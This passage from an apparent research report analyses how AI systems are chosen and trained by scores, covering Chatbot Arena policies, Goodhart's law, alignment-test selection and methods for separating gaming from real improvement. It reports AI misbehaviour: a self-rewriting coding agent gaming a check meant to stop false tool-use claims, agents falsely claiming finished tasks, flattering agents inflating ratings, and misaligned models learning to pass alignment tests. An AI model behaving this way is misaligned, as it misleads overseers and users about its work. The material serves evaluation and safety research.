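To see how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

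| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which equals a rise of about 200 Bradley-Terry points against the same opponent. That is far more than luck would add to the best of 50 variants. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, so the result does not measure a gain on the Arena itself. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, since human voters might not have favored the model as much as the AI judge did. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings had closely matched the Arena's, but that match might not hold for models trained on Arena data.

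The researchers see a risk of overfitting because MMLU scores fell slightly while ArenaHard scores rose. But practice with users' questions might make a model more helpful in conversation without teaching it any law or chemistry, and MMLU would not measure that improvement. A better test would have people outside the Arena ask the three copies their own questions and rate the answers, with someone checking the facts.

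How much of the gain is real improvement also depends on who will use the model. Arena users are disproportionately software developers and people who like puzzles. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concern Star Trek and none mention Chaucer. The site also limits questions to 12,000 characters, which rules out long documents. A developer whose customers resemble Arena users would be preparing its model for their real needs. The company with the four customer-service agents would probably gain less, because its customers want refunds rather than help with code or puzzles.

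### How models left the Arena

The Arena's published rule allowed the organisers to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same price or less. The "and/or" makes it unclear whether a model had to meet one condition or both. The price comparison is also unclear, because prices vary between sellers and the Arena hosted many models for free.

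The organisers' code listed 47 retired models. The researchers found that 205 of 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing in battles in March and April 2025, and they describe all 205 as silently withdrawn. But by their own percentages, about 107 open models disappeared without notice, and these made up 64% of such cases, which implies a total of about 167. The 205 appear to include models on the organisers' list.

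Some of these models may simply have lost their place to others, because the site has a limited number of votes to distribute and favours new models and high scorers. About 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones had stopped appearing, a fairly small difference. Notice was much more uneven, with the official list covering 30% of proprietary models but only 2.4% of open-weight ones.

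Removing a model can change the ratings of those that remain. The researchers simulated four models, A to D, and two kinds of question. D does badly on the first kind. On the second, it beats B 80% of the time and C 90% of the time, but loses to A 80% of the time. The first 1,000 battles mostly use the first kind of question, and the next 1,000 mostly use the second.

If D leaves halfway, its rating mainly reflects the questions it is bad at. B and C end up too high because they no longer face D, which would beat them on the new questions, and A ends up too low because it misses many easy wins over D. These errors are a selection effect, since none of the models has changed.

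D's rating can be very inaccurate. D beats B only 10% of the time on the first kind of question, which corresponds to a rating about 380 points below B's. If the two kinds were equally common, D would win 45% of its battles with B and be rated only 35 points lower.

In a second simulation, with seven models, part of the ranking was wrong when too few pairs of models had been compared. In the extreme case, where no model in one group is ever compared with a model in another, the votes cannot determine how the groups rank against each other. The researchers did not show that the real Arena had reached that point. The first problem is more likely to have occurred, since the mix of questions on the real site did shift.

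If the company rated its agents by paired comparisons, retiring one could change the other agents' ratings. Its composite avoids this problem because it uses fixed ranges.

### What the organisers changed

The organisers denied having a secret policy. They said they had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and had published scores only for models that developers went on to release. Willison found their first response disappointing because it didn't address the main criticism, that a developer could test dozens of models and disclose only the best one. In a fuller reply, they argued that the advantage was small and promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

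The researchers had asked for several changes. Set beside the policy that LMArena (2025) published in September, they fared as follows:

| Request | September 2025 policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Not adopted: the developer gets the results privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: several allowed, subject to capacity |
| List every retired model | Adopted |
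| Set clear criteria for removal | The 3,000-vote threshold is gone, and the remaining grounds are examples |

Under the same policy, if a developer tested a model privately before release, the site marks its score as preliminary until the public version has enough new votes. The new votes correct for luck in the earlier score. If they come from the released model, they would also gradually expose a tested variant that differed from it. Developers can still choose from many attempts without saying how many they made.

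According to the policy, the calculation also reweights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the ratings. Reweighting can correct for uneven numbers of battles, but it can't show how a model would have done on questions that users began asking after it was retired.

By then the academic project had become a company. In January, LMArena (2026) reported a valuation of $1.7 billion and said its revenue came from evaluations it sold to AI laboratories and other businesses. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories that used its evaluations to improve their models. UA.News reported that the company, now called Arena, raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*). Arena therefore earns money from some of the developers it ranks, but it also has a strong commercial reason to protect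 the ranking's reputation. Neither fact is evidence that payments have affected any rating.

Arena's policy, last updated in April, still lets developers test several private variants (Arena, 2026). Arena now also uses the votes in a router called Max, which sends each question to the model it rates most capable of answering it, so a preference rating can decide directly which model does the work. In July, the company introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models trained on users' past preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. A developer that learned how to get high scores from those reward models could rise in that ranking without winning over any new voters.

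In October, Arena added an Alignment Index for AI agents. It measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, in which an agent falsely claims to have finished a task. An agent that does this may still win votes from users who don't check its work.

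## Does choosing systems by a score differ from training them on it?

Developers could use Chatbot Arena both to choose between finished models and to train new ones, and the customer-service company uses its score for both. Choosing systems by a score is often safer than training them on it, but only under conditions that a real fleet may not meet.

Most of the support for this is theoretical: a thought experiment, some results in probability and a computer simulation. The only experiment with real AI systems used coding agents that rewrote their own software.

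### Discarding the failures

AI safety researchers have compared these two uses of a score with a thought experiment. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an AI system, but only 10% of them produce an *aligned* system, meaning one that does what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail.

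Suppose the developer first trains each system without using the test, then tests it once. If the system fails, the developer throws it away and tries another idea at random. Out of 1,000 systems, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 |

Half of the systems that pass are aligned, so the test raises the developer's chance of ending up with an aligned system from 10% to 50%. Much of the training work is wasted, because only 18% of systems pass and the developer has to train between five and six, on average, to get one that does.

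Now suppose the developer instead trains the systems with a penalty for failing the test. Suppose also that a small change would make any misaligned system pass without making it aligned. Training would probably produce that change. All 1,000 systems would then pass, but only 10% would be aligned.

The first strategy discards the 810 misaligned systems that would have failed, while the second trains them to pass. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, but the 10% figure is a guess about what training would do. The guess is plausible for a test that is easy to game, because training on a learned reward has often raised the reward and lowered quality.

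### Candidates that fail together

The calculation treats each new system as an independent draw, but one developer's ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, in which case 20% of the developer's ideas work, or hard, in which case none do. On average, 10% still work. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a system that passes in either case. If alignment is easy, 69% of passing systems are aligned, and if it is hard, none are. The overall chance that the developer's passing system is aligned is therefore 35%, not the 50% given by assuming independent draws.

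A run of failures should further lower the developer's confidence in a system that then passes. If ten systems fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that it is aligned is about 19%, because ten failures suggest that alignment is hard. The same problem would arise if all the candidates shared an underlying model with a weakness that the developer's test often missed.

The argument also depends on a reasonable share of the candidates being aligned. If only 1% are aligned, and aligned systems are just twice as likely to pass as the others, a system that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several weak tests can make up for this if their errors are independent. Passing seven such tests would raise the chance to 56%. Tests that tend to miss the same problems would help much less.

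Real developers also look at what failed and try something that seems more likely to pass, rather than picking their next idea at random. If B's developers read the failed test conversations and write instructions for those cases, they are using the test much as a training program would, only more slowly. A pass or fail result gives them less information than a full record of every mistake, so overfitting is usually a smaller problem when developers use a test only to choose between systems. But the more developers use the results to decide what to try next, the less the 50% applies.

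### When training on the test is better

Critics of the argument object that it holds the share of aligned candidates fixed, although training on a test might raise that share. Bayes' rule makes the trade-off explicit:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned systems ÷ pass rate of misaligned systems)

Without training on the test, the odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio of pass rates is 9, which gives even odds. Training on the test can change both numbers:

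| Effect of training on the test | Aligned before the test | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on it | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Systems learn only to fool it | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| More become aligned, but the test becomes useless | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| More become aligned, and the test keeps some value | 40% | 3 | 67% |

The last row gives a better result than discarding failures, even though the test has become much less accurate. This is most plausible if the developer trains on the test early, while the model is too weak to fool it, and if the habits the model forms at that stage persist. The critics give reasons why this might happen but don't measure how often it does.

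Training can also make a test worse than no test. If a test penalises a model for every mistake it admits, an honest model with a few small faults might score lower than one that has learned never to admit any. The ratio of pass rates would then fall below 1, and the developer would do better to take the first system it trained.

Cost also affects the choice. A laboratory that can afford only one large training run can't train five models and discard four. Before that run, it could try its ideas on small, cheap models and drop the ones that do badly on the test. The customer-service company can more easily afford to discard agents, at least if a new candidate is only a new set of instructions for an existing model.

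### A composite lets some failures through

In the thought experiment, a system that fails the test is eliminated, but under a composite score it only loses points. Suppose the company gives the test a weight of 0.2 and counts a pass as 100 and a fail as 0. An agent that fails can still reach the cutpoint of 70 if its other metrics average 87.5, while an agent that passes needs an average of only 62.5.

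Suppose every agent that passes the test reaches the cutpoint, and so do 30% of those that fail. The 30% is invented for this example and comes from no study. Out of 1,000 candidates, the company would keep:

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 90 | 90 |
| Failed it but reached the cutpoint | 3 | 243 |
| Total kept | 93 | 333 |

Only 93 of the 426 agents kept are aligned, or about 22%. The test is as accurate as before, but the composite loses most of the improvement the test added. Keeping even a small share of the agents that fail noticeably lowers the aligned share, because so many of them are misaligned. If 5% of the failures reached the cutpoint, the aligned share would be 41%, and at 10% it would be 35%. Requiring every agent to pass the test would bring it back to 50%.

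The example assumes that aligned and misaligned agents that fail do equally well on the other metrics. If misaligned agents flattered customers and half of the ones that failed still reached the cutpoint, the aligned share would drop to 16%.

### Raising the cutpoint

The company might try to fix this with a stricter cutpoint. Whether that would raise the true quality of the agents it keeps depends on how large the errors in the score can get. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define three ways in which a score can lose its value as the cutpoint keeps rising:

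- **Benign:** Among the systems above the cutpoint, the score becomes less and less useful for telling which is better, but their average quality keeps rising.
- **Weak:** Their average quality stays below some level short of the best possible.
- **Strong:** Their average quality falls towards the worst possible.

In the benign case, the average true quality of the agents above the cutpoint keeps rising as the cutpoint rises. In a typical weak case it rises and then levels off, and in a typical strong case it rises and then falls.

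The fleet from the calculations about luck, where the noise follows a bell curve and the reliability is 0.8, is a benign case. However high the company raises the cutpoint, each extra point in the average score of the agents it keeps still raises their average true quality by 0.8 points. The correlation between score and quality falls from 0.89 in the whole fleet to 0.53 among the top 1%, but those agents are still the best group the company could pick by score.

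A few agents with a large exploit would change this. Suppose one agent in 100 has a true quality of 40 but has learned tricks that raise its average score to 90:

| Cutpoint | Average true quality of agents kept, noise only | With one exploiter in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| 80 | 80.4 | 75.1 |
| 85 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| 90 | 87.5 | 50.5 |

Raising the cutpoint from 70 to 80 helps in both columns. At 90, more than three quarters of the agents kept in the second column are exploiters, and the company would have done better to keep half the fleet.

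*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works out a weak case in which quality has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, so each extra point of error reduces its likelihood by the same factor. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and errors add 10 points to the score on average, the agents kept at a cutpoint of 70 have an average quality of 79. At a cutpoint of 90 the average is 87.5, and at 100 it is 90. Raising the cutpoint above 100 rejects more agents without raising the average quality of those kept.

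The paper also gives a rough limit on how selective to be when errors have thick tails, meaning very large errors are not especially rare. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, the smallest safe fraction to keep is about √(1/ρ² − 1). That is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Keeping just the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is far too cautious for bell-curve errors. In the fleet with noise only, the correlation is 0.89, yet the top 1% have an average quality of 84, compared with 74 for the top half.

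These results assume that an agent's error is unrelated to its quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption, which matters because poor agents may have the most to gain from gaming the score. When quality and error follow bell curves, the outcome stays benign as long as quality varies more than error. Selection can even work better if weaker agents get the more favourable errors. If quality and error had a correlation of −0.5 in the fleet, each extra point of score would bring a full point of quality instead of 0.8. The errors would move weak agents' scores up towards the middle and good agents' scores down, so an agent would need unusually high quality to reach the top.

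In the second example, weaker systems again get larger errors, but the errors have a thick tail, and average quality falls towards zero as the cutpoint rises. Doubling a high cutpoint divides average quality by about four in one version of the example and by about eight in another with a somewhat thinner tail. To predict the effect of a stricter cutpoint, the company would therefore need to know how large the errors get and which agents have them.

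Maier and colleagues think the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap between a measure and what developers want can grow in any direction the measure leaves free. The company's composite has some protection against this because each metric runs from 0 to 100, so no error can grow without limit. A false user rating can add at most 30 points. But task success has a weight of 0.5, so false "solved" marks could add up to 50 points, enough to lift a very poor agent above most honest ones.

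Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several metrics might make a measure more robust, and leave this for future work. Averaging the metrics would reduce ordinary noise but protect less against an exploit in a single metric.

### When the winners become parents

So far, every new candidate has come from the same source. A company might instead build next month's agents from copies of this month's best ones. In the thought experiment, half of the systems that pass are misaligned. If the misaligned ones passed by luck, a second test of the copies would raise the aligned share to 90%. If they passed because of a trait that the copies inherit, the second test would not catch it, just as a retest would not catch B's flattery.

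The trait will spread if it raises the score even slightly. Suppose each misaligned system leaves 10% more copies per generation than an aligned one. Starting from 50%, the aligned share would fall to 28% after ten generations and 13% after twenty. Repeated selection would have much the same effect as training on the test, even though no system was trained on it.

Eicher (2026) studies this process with a computer simulation in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a fixed number of "beliefs". Every belief has a *signal*, which is how good it looks on a test, and a *value*, which is how much good it does in the world. A model's score is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions happen to involve. Models with higher scores are more likely to be parents of the next generation, and value does not directly affect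 which models reproduce. A belief is called *deceptive* if it has a positive signal and a negative value, whether or not there is any intent to deceive.

In the simplest version, children are exact copies of their parents, and the result depends mainly on the correlation between signal and value. If the correlation is zero, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive at the start, and selection raises this to 35% by the end. If it is perfect, no beliefs are deceptive. The strength of selection affects how fast the population settles more than where it ends up.

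Eicher then draws beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. He calls it "troubling" that a deceptive cluster with a share of just 0.1 leads to a final deceptive ratio of 0.318. But the 0.1 is the share of beliefs that come from the deceptive cluster, while the deceptive ratio includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from. Many neutral beliefs fit that description by chance.

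An earlier write-up, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, gives the cluster settings. With those settings, about 8% of benign beliefs, 31% of neutral ones and 91% of those in the deceptive cluster count as deceptive. The ratio therefore starts between 0.27 and 0.30, depending on how the program divides the remaining share between the other two clusters, and rises by at most about 0.05, to 0.318. Deceptive beliefs did spread in this simulation, but they did not triple. The rise from 25% to 35% in the simplest version is better evidence because both figures measure the same thing.

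Random changes between generations, or *mutations*, make the score a much worse guide to true value. Under the strongest selection, mutations raise the average final score from 0.70 to 0.96, but average true value with mutation is −0.083, compared with −0.058 under the weakest selection. An operator who looked only at the scores would see rapid progress even though the population had become slightly more harmful.

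Eicher also tries several remedies and compares each with a baseline that has no mutation and a fixed test:

| Remedy | Change in score | Change in true value | Change in deceptive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 | not given |
| Improve the evaluator's ability to detect value | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −0.044 |
| Both, with mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 | −0.087 |

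Adaptive questions alone made the results worse. Eicher suggests they may temporarily disrupt the population before it adapts. Combining them with a better evaluator and mutation gave the best result, perhaps because mutation supplies new beliefs and the better evaluator favours the good ones. The gain of 0.122 is modest on the simulation's scale, where benign beliefs have an average value of 0.7 and those in the deceptive cluster average −0.7.

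It isn't clear how much of that gain comes from the combination itself. According to the settings in the earlier write-up, the combined run also had a higher target for the evaluator (a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.9), more frequent updates and a different kind of test. Eicher acknowledges that he did not try the remedies in pairs. In his conclusion, he also lists the score among the things that improved significantly, although his results show no detectable change in it.

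A larger limitation is that the simulation improves the evaluator by raising the correlation between signal and value, which a real company would have to find out how to do. The simulation also treats beliefs as independent of one another and uses the same evaluator for every model. It shows that copying high scorers can spread harmful traits that look good on a test, but its figures can't be used to predict how fast this would happen in a real fleet.

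### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Researchers have tried selection over generations with real AI agents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it read and edit files. The language model stays fixed, and the software evolves:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high benchmark scores and few children.
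2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a change to its software.
3. It makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

This lies between choosing and training. The benchmark score influences which agents become parents, but each parent also learns from its failures on the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. They also tested the best agent from each run on the benchmark it had not used:

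| Agent evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The third row is good evidence of real improvement, because an agent that evolved without Polyglot scored almost as well on that benchmark as one that evolved on it. Many of the changes were also ordinary good engineering, such as a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing all of it. The best SWE-bench agent kept its advantage when run with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% compared with 19.0% for the first agent.

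The fourth row is weaker because a gain of 4.5 points on a test of 200 tasks is only about one standard error. The Polyglot run also shows a sign of inflation. Its best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, so almost a third of its apparent gain disappeared. Luck in the top score or software that suited those 50 tasks could explain this.

The archive also kept agents that scored lower than their parents, and two of these were ancestors of the best agent in the SWE-bench run. A company that retired every agent that did worse than its predecessor would have ended that line. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, the results were worse. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure for a whole *clade*,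 the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

Zhang and colleagues also report a case of gaming. In a separate run, they used the same method to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, such as programs that test code. They scored each agent with an automatic check on its records from three tasks. One agent raised its score without solving the underlying problem. The researchers call this "objective hacking". They had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and found that such gaming was more frequent when the code was visible.

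## How can a decision rule separate improvement from gaming and luck?

When the company retires agent D, the fleet's average score rises from 64.6 to 68.3, although no agent has improved. The cause is easy to spot in a fleet of four, but the company needs a method to find it in a fleet of several hundred, where agents join, leave and are retrained every month.

These methods come mostly from economics, education research and machine-learning contests, and none of the studies applied them to a fleet of AI agents. The sample sizes and most of the worked examples are calculated from invented figures.

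### Splitting a fleet's gain into parts

An industry's average productivity can rise because firms improve or because weak firms close. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, separate the two, and their formula works for scores as well:

change in the mean = (S₂ − S₁) + p(E₂ − S₂) + r(S₁ − X₁)

S₁ and S₂ are the surviving agents' average scores in the first and second months. E₂ is the new agents' average, X₁ is the retired agents' average, p is the share of new agents in the second month's fleet, and r is the share of retired agents in the first month's. Suppose the company replaces D with a new agent, N:

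| Agent | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 74 |
| B | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| C | 63.5 | 65.5 |
| D | 53.5 | retired |
| N | not yet in use | 69 |
| Mean | 64.6 | 70.0 |

The survivors account for 2.0 points of the 5.4-point rise, and D's retirement accounts for 3.7. N lowers the mean by 0.3 because it scores below the average of the agents it joins.

An older method compares new agents with the first month's mean of 64.6, so it would attribute a gain of 1.1 points to N. Melitz and Polanec show that such a comparison overstates the contribution of newcomers whenever the survivors are improving. In Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity rose by 40% to 50% between 1995 and 2000, these errors amounted to up to 10 percentage points of growth.

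If the company weights each agent by its share of conversations, the average can also rise because customers move between agents. Sending half of all conversations to A and a quarter each to B and C would raise their first-month average from 68.3 to 69.5. Melitz and Polanec measure this reallocation separately from the survivors' unweighted average.

The survivors' 2.0 points still mix improvement, gaming and luck, and the 3.7 points from D's retirement also include luck. If reliability is 0.8, as assumed earlier for a large fleet, and there is no gaming, retiring D should raise average true quality by about 3.0 points.

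### Retesting on hidden questions

B rose from 68.5 to 71.5 after retraining. The company can check whether B really improved by using a held-out test, which nobody has used to train agents or to choose between them. The test's new conversations bring new random errors, so an earlier lucky week won't raise B's score on them, and neither will any answers B learned for the old questions.

A retest that relies on ratings would not detect flattery, so the company has to measure quality in another way, such as by checking payment records to see whether refunds arrived. The hidden test misses any trick that its measurements cannot detect.

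The company also needs a baseline. It can keep a copy of the old B and give both versions the same hidden conversations, a comparison schools can't make with last year's teacher. The difference in scores shows how B changed, without the effect of an easier month.

### Leaving some agents unretrained

A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the retraining programme caused a recovery. Zhong and colleagues at Cisco report that the share of thumbs-up ratings for meeting notes in Webex rose from roughly 69% to 81% over two months. The summaries may have improved, but different users may have rated them or the meetings may have been easier to summarise. Zhong and colleagues use these figures for monitoring and base their main conclusions on other tests.

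Ho and colleagues point out that benchmarks and audits can't establish what a system causes, because a causal claim needs a control group. The company could create one by choosing half of the agents in its retraining band at random and leaving them unchanged for a month. It could then give every agent both the usual test and a hidden test of real outcomes:

| Group | First score | Second score | Hidden test |
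|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 65.0 | 69.0 | 67.5 |
| Left alone | 65.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 |

The retrained agents' scores rose by 4 points. Scores also rose by 1 point among the agents left alone, so regression to the mean, easier questions or some other cause shared by both groups explains 1 point of the retrained agents' gain. Retraining added the other 3 points but raised results on the hidden test by only 1.5 points. If the hidden test measures true quality on the same scale as the score, half of the 3-point gain is improvement and the rest is gaming.

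Without the hidden test, the company would know that retraining raised scores by 3 points but not whether customers gained anything. It would credit retraining with the extra point if it had no control group.

If retraining helps, customers of the agents that are not retrained are worse off. The company can limit this harm by delaying retraining instead of cancelling it, and by excluding agents with dangerous faults from the experiment. If it excludes those agents, it will learn nothing about how well retraining works on dangerous faults.

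### Comparing agents on either side of a cutpoint

If the company won't leave anyone out at random, it can compare agents just below its cutpoint with those just above it, as Chay and colleagues did with Chilean schools. This method, called *regression discontinuity*, works by fitting

next result = α × (1 if below the cutpoint, otherwise 0) + f(first score) + error

Here f is a smooth curve or line that ordinarily relates the first score to the next result, and α is the jump at the cutpoint. If retraining works, agents just below 70 should do better next time than the trend among agents above 70 predicts.

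Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, applied this method to a rule much like the company's. In 2009 the public schools of Washington, DC, introduced IMPACT, which gave each teacher a weighted score from 100 to 400. Teachers who scored below 175 lost their jobs immediately. Those who scored between 175 and 249 lost theirs if they did not reach 250 within a year. Teachers who scored 350 or more earned a bonus of up to $25,000.

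Dee and Wyckoff used 4,178 yearly teacher records to study the cutpoint at 250. After the first year's scores, falling just below it had no clear effect on teachers' later performance. After the second year's scores, falling just below it made teachers about 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily, compared with about 20% who left from just above it. Those who stayed scored 12.6 points higher the next year than the trend predicted, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The threat seems to have both changed who remained and raised their scores.

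Those two effects may overlap, because teachers who expected to do better anyway may have been more likely to stay. Dee and Wyckoff doubt that teachers could predict this, and argue that the distinction matters little for policy. It would matter to the company, because a gain that came only from which agents remained wouldn't be evidence that retraining works.

The 12.6-point gain is also measured on IMPACT's own score. Principals did some of the scoring and probably knew which teachers were at risk, so they could have marked them more generously. Dee, James and Wyckoff (2021) cite a study that also found early gains in pupils' achievement, which is some evidence of real improvement.

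The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government reviewer of education research, was stricter and rated the 2013 working paper as not meeting its standards, because it lacked information about who had left the sample and how similar the groups were at the start (WWC 2014). That makes the result less certain but doesn't show that it is wrong. Dee and Wyckoff (2015) later published the study in a journal.

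### How gaming breaks the comparison

A regression discontinuity, which compares agents just above and just below a cutoff, fails when some developers can move their agents just over the cutoff, because agents on the two sides then differ in more than luck. Ordinary effort to raise a score doesn't invalidate the comparison.

Suppose the cutoff is 70. Half of the agents that score 70 are honest, and the other half would have scored 68 but gained 2 points by flattering customers. With a fleet average of 70 and a reliability of 0.8, the honest agents have an average true quality of 70 and the flatterers 68.4, so the average just above the cutoff is 69.2. Honest agents just below it average almost 70. If the company retrains the agents below the cutoff and the retraining does nothing, comparing the two sides on a hidden test will still make it look as if retraining added about 0.8 points.

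Dee and Wyckoff checked for this problem with McCrary's test for bunching and found no sign of it. They also used teachers' initial scores, before any appeals. The company should likewise use each agent's first score, because retesting agents until they pass would favor those that were luckiest or retested most often.

Even a valid comparison applies only near the cutpoint. Retraining that helps agents scoring 69 may do nothing for an agent scoring 57.

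### How many agents does each method need?

A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The following figures apply it to an effect of 2 points in the large fleet used earlier, where true quality has a standard deviation of 6 and a test's noise is 3:

| Method | Agents needed in the comparison | Approximate size of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test of old and new versions | 1, with tests about 35 times the usual length | 1 |
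| Half of flagged agents left unretrained | about 130 | 260 |
| Comparison within 5 points of the cutpoint | about 510 | 940 |

The cutpoint method needs about four times as many agents as the random experiment because it has to estimate a trend on each side of the cutpoint as well as the jump. Detecting an effect of 4 points would take a quarter of the numbers shown. If a fifth of the flagged agents were left unretrained, instead of half, the second row would rise from 130 agents to about 200.

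A company with four agents can therefore use only the first method. It can establish that a particular retraining helped B, but not how well its retraining works in general. It could also pool several years of random choices, if the retraining process and the test stayed much the same.

### Replacing trade-offs with floors

These methods measure the effects a rule has already had. A company can also change the rule to make gaming less effective, for example by requiring a minimum score on each metric.

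*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licensing scheme for AI based on minimum scores. It would score each planned use of a system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. For high-risk uses, a system must reach the minimum on all five. Where lives or critical infrastructure are at stake, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also reach the minimum. The proposal allows weighted sums only for low-risk administrative uses.

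The proposal is untested, and its scoring needs correcting. It defines the risk score as the likelihood and severity of harm but requires a high score to pass, so taken literally, more dangerous systems would pass more easily. Saparning presumably means a reversed scale, on which high scores are safe.

Floors can also reject good systems by chance. Suppose a system is truly 5 points above all five minimums, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points:

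| Rule | Good system, 5 points above every floor | System 2 points below one floor and far above the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Every score reaches its floor | 78% pass | 25% pass |
| Every 95% interval lies above its floor | under 1% pass | under 1% pass |

Under the stricter rule, a system must score about 12 points above every floor to have a 90% chance of approval. Longer tests would narrow the intervals and reduce that margin. An operator with little money for testing has to choose between approving more bad systems and rejecting more good ones.

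Each floor also creates another cutpoint where a little gaming can change the outcome. IMPACT used a milder rule for basic professional conduct, such as attendance and punctuality. Good conduct earned no extra points, but bad conduct could lower a teacher's score. In 2011–12, 12% of teachers lost an average of 19 points this way. Teachers couldn't use good attendance to make up for poor teaching, but a strong teacher could still offset the penalty, which a floor would not allow.

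### Hiding what the test will cover

Developers can't specialise in a test if they don't know what it will contain. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game. The evaluator announces its scoring rule, a developer chooses what kind of model to build, and the evaluator then draws a task at random from those it knows. The developer wants a high score, while society wants good performance on every task that matters, including tasks the evaluator doesn't know.

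They first prove that for any fixed published test, there is some possible set of social needs that it fails to serve. A published test may still serve the company's actual needs well. With a random task, the developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might appear, in proportion to how likely it thinks each task is. Their main result limits the loss to society:

loss ≤ 4 × B × TV

B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV is the *total variation distance* between the developer's expectations and the tasks' real importance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two across all tasks.

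Suppose refunds, deliveries and data protection matter equally, but developers expect 45% of the test to cover refunds, 45% deliveries and 10% data protection. The distance between these two sets of weights is 0.23, so the limit on the loss is 0.93 × B. This guarantees almost nothing, since no model can lose more than B. The formula is useful only if the distance is well below a quarter, so the weights developers expect must roughly match how much each area matters.

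Repeated use also reveals what hidden tests cover. Truong and colleagues consider a developer who starts with accurate beliefs about what matters but learns what the evaluator tends to ask. If the evaluator draws k tasks in each of t rounds from a world of F possible tasks, the limit becomes 4B × kt/(kt + F). With 400 possible tasks, it guarantees nothing after about 33 rounds if the evaluator draws 4 tasks per round, or after about four rounds if the evaluator draws 32. Drawing fewer tasks makes the guarantee last longer but gives noisier scores.

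The remedy is to keep finding gaps in the test, for example through user complaints or audits, and to shift its content towards them. To try this, Truong and colleagues first used the answers of 48 AI test-takers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, to estimate how far each question depends on eight underlying skills. They then simulated an evaluator who knew only questions that depend on four of those skills, and a developer with a fixed budget to divide among all eight.

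When the developer knew about all eight skills and could sample enough questions, the random test led it close to the best possible division, but the published test did not. Over 200 rounds without corrections, the developer increasingly specialised in what the evaluator asked, and did so faster when the evaluator used more questions per round. With corrections, this specialisation grew at first and then shrank.

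The simulation uses real exam data, but a formula stands in for the developer and nobody trained a model. It therefore shows that the theory behaves as expected under its own assumptions. Truong and colleagues also offer a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but the result depends on the scale of the scores. With 400 possible tasks, corrections to a tenth of the test each round, and a standard deviation between tasks of 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, the formula gives about 2 tasks. Putting the same scores on a 0-to-100 scale changes the result to as many tasks as possible. Before using the formula, an operator would have to decide how much noise to accept to prevent a given amount of specialisation.

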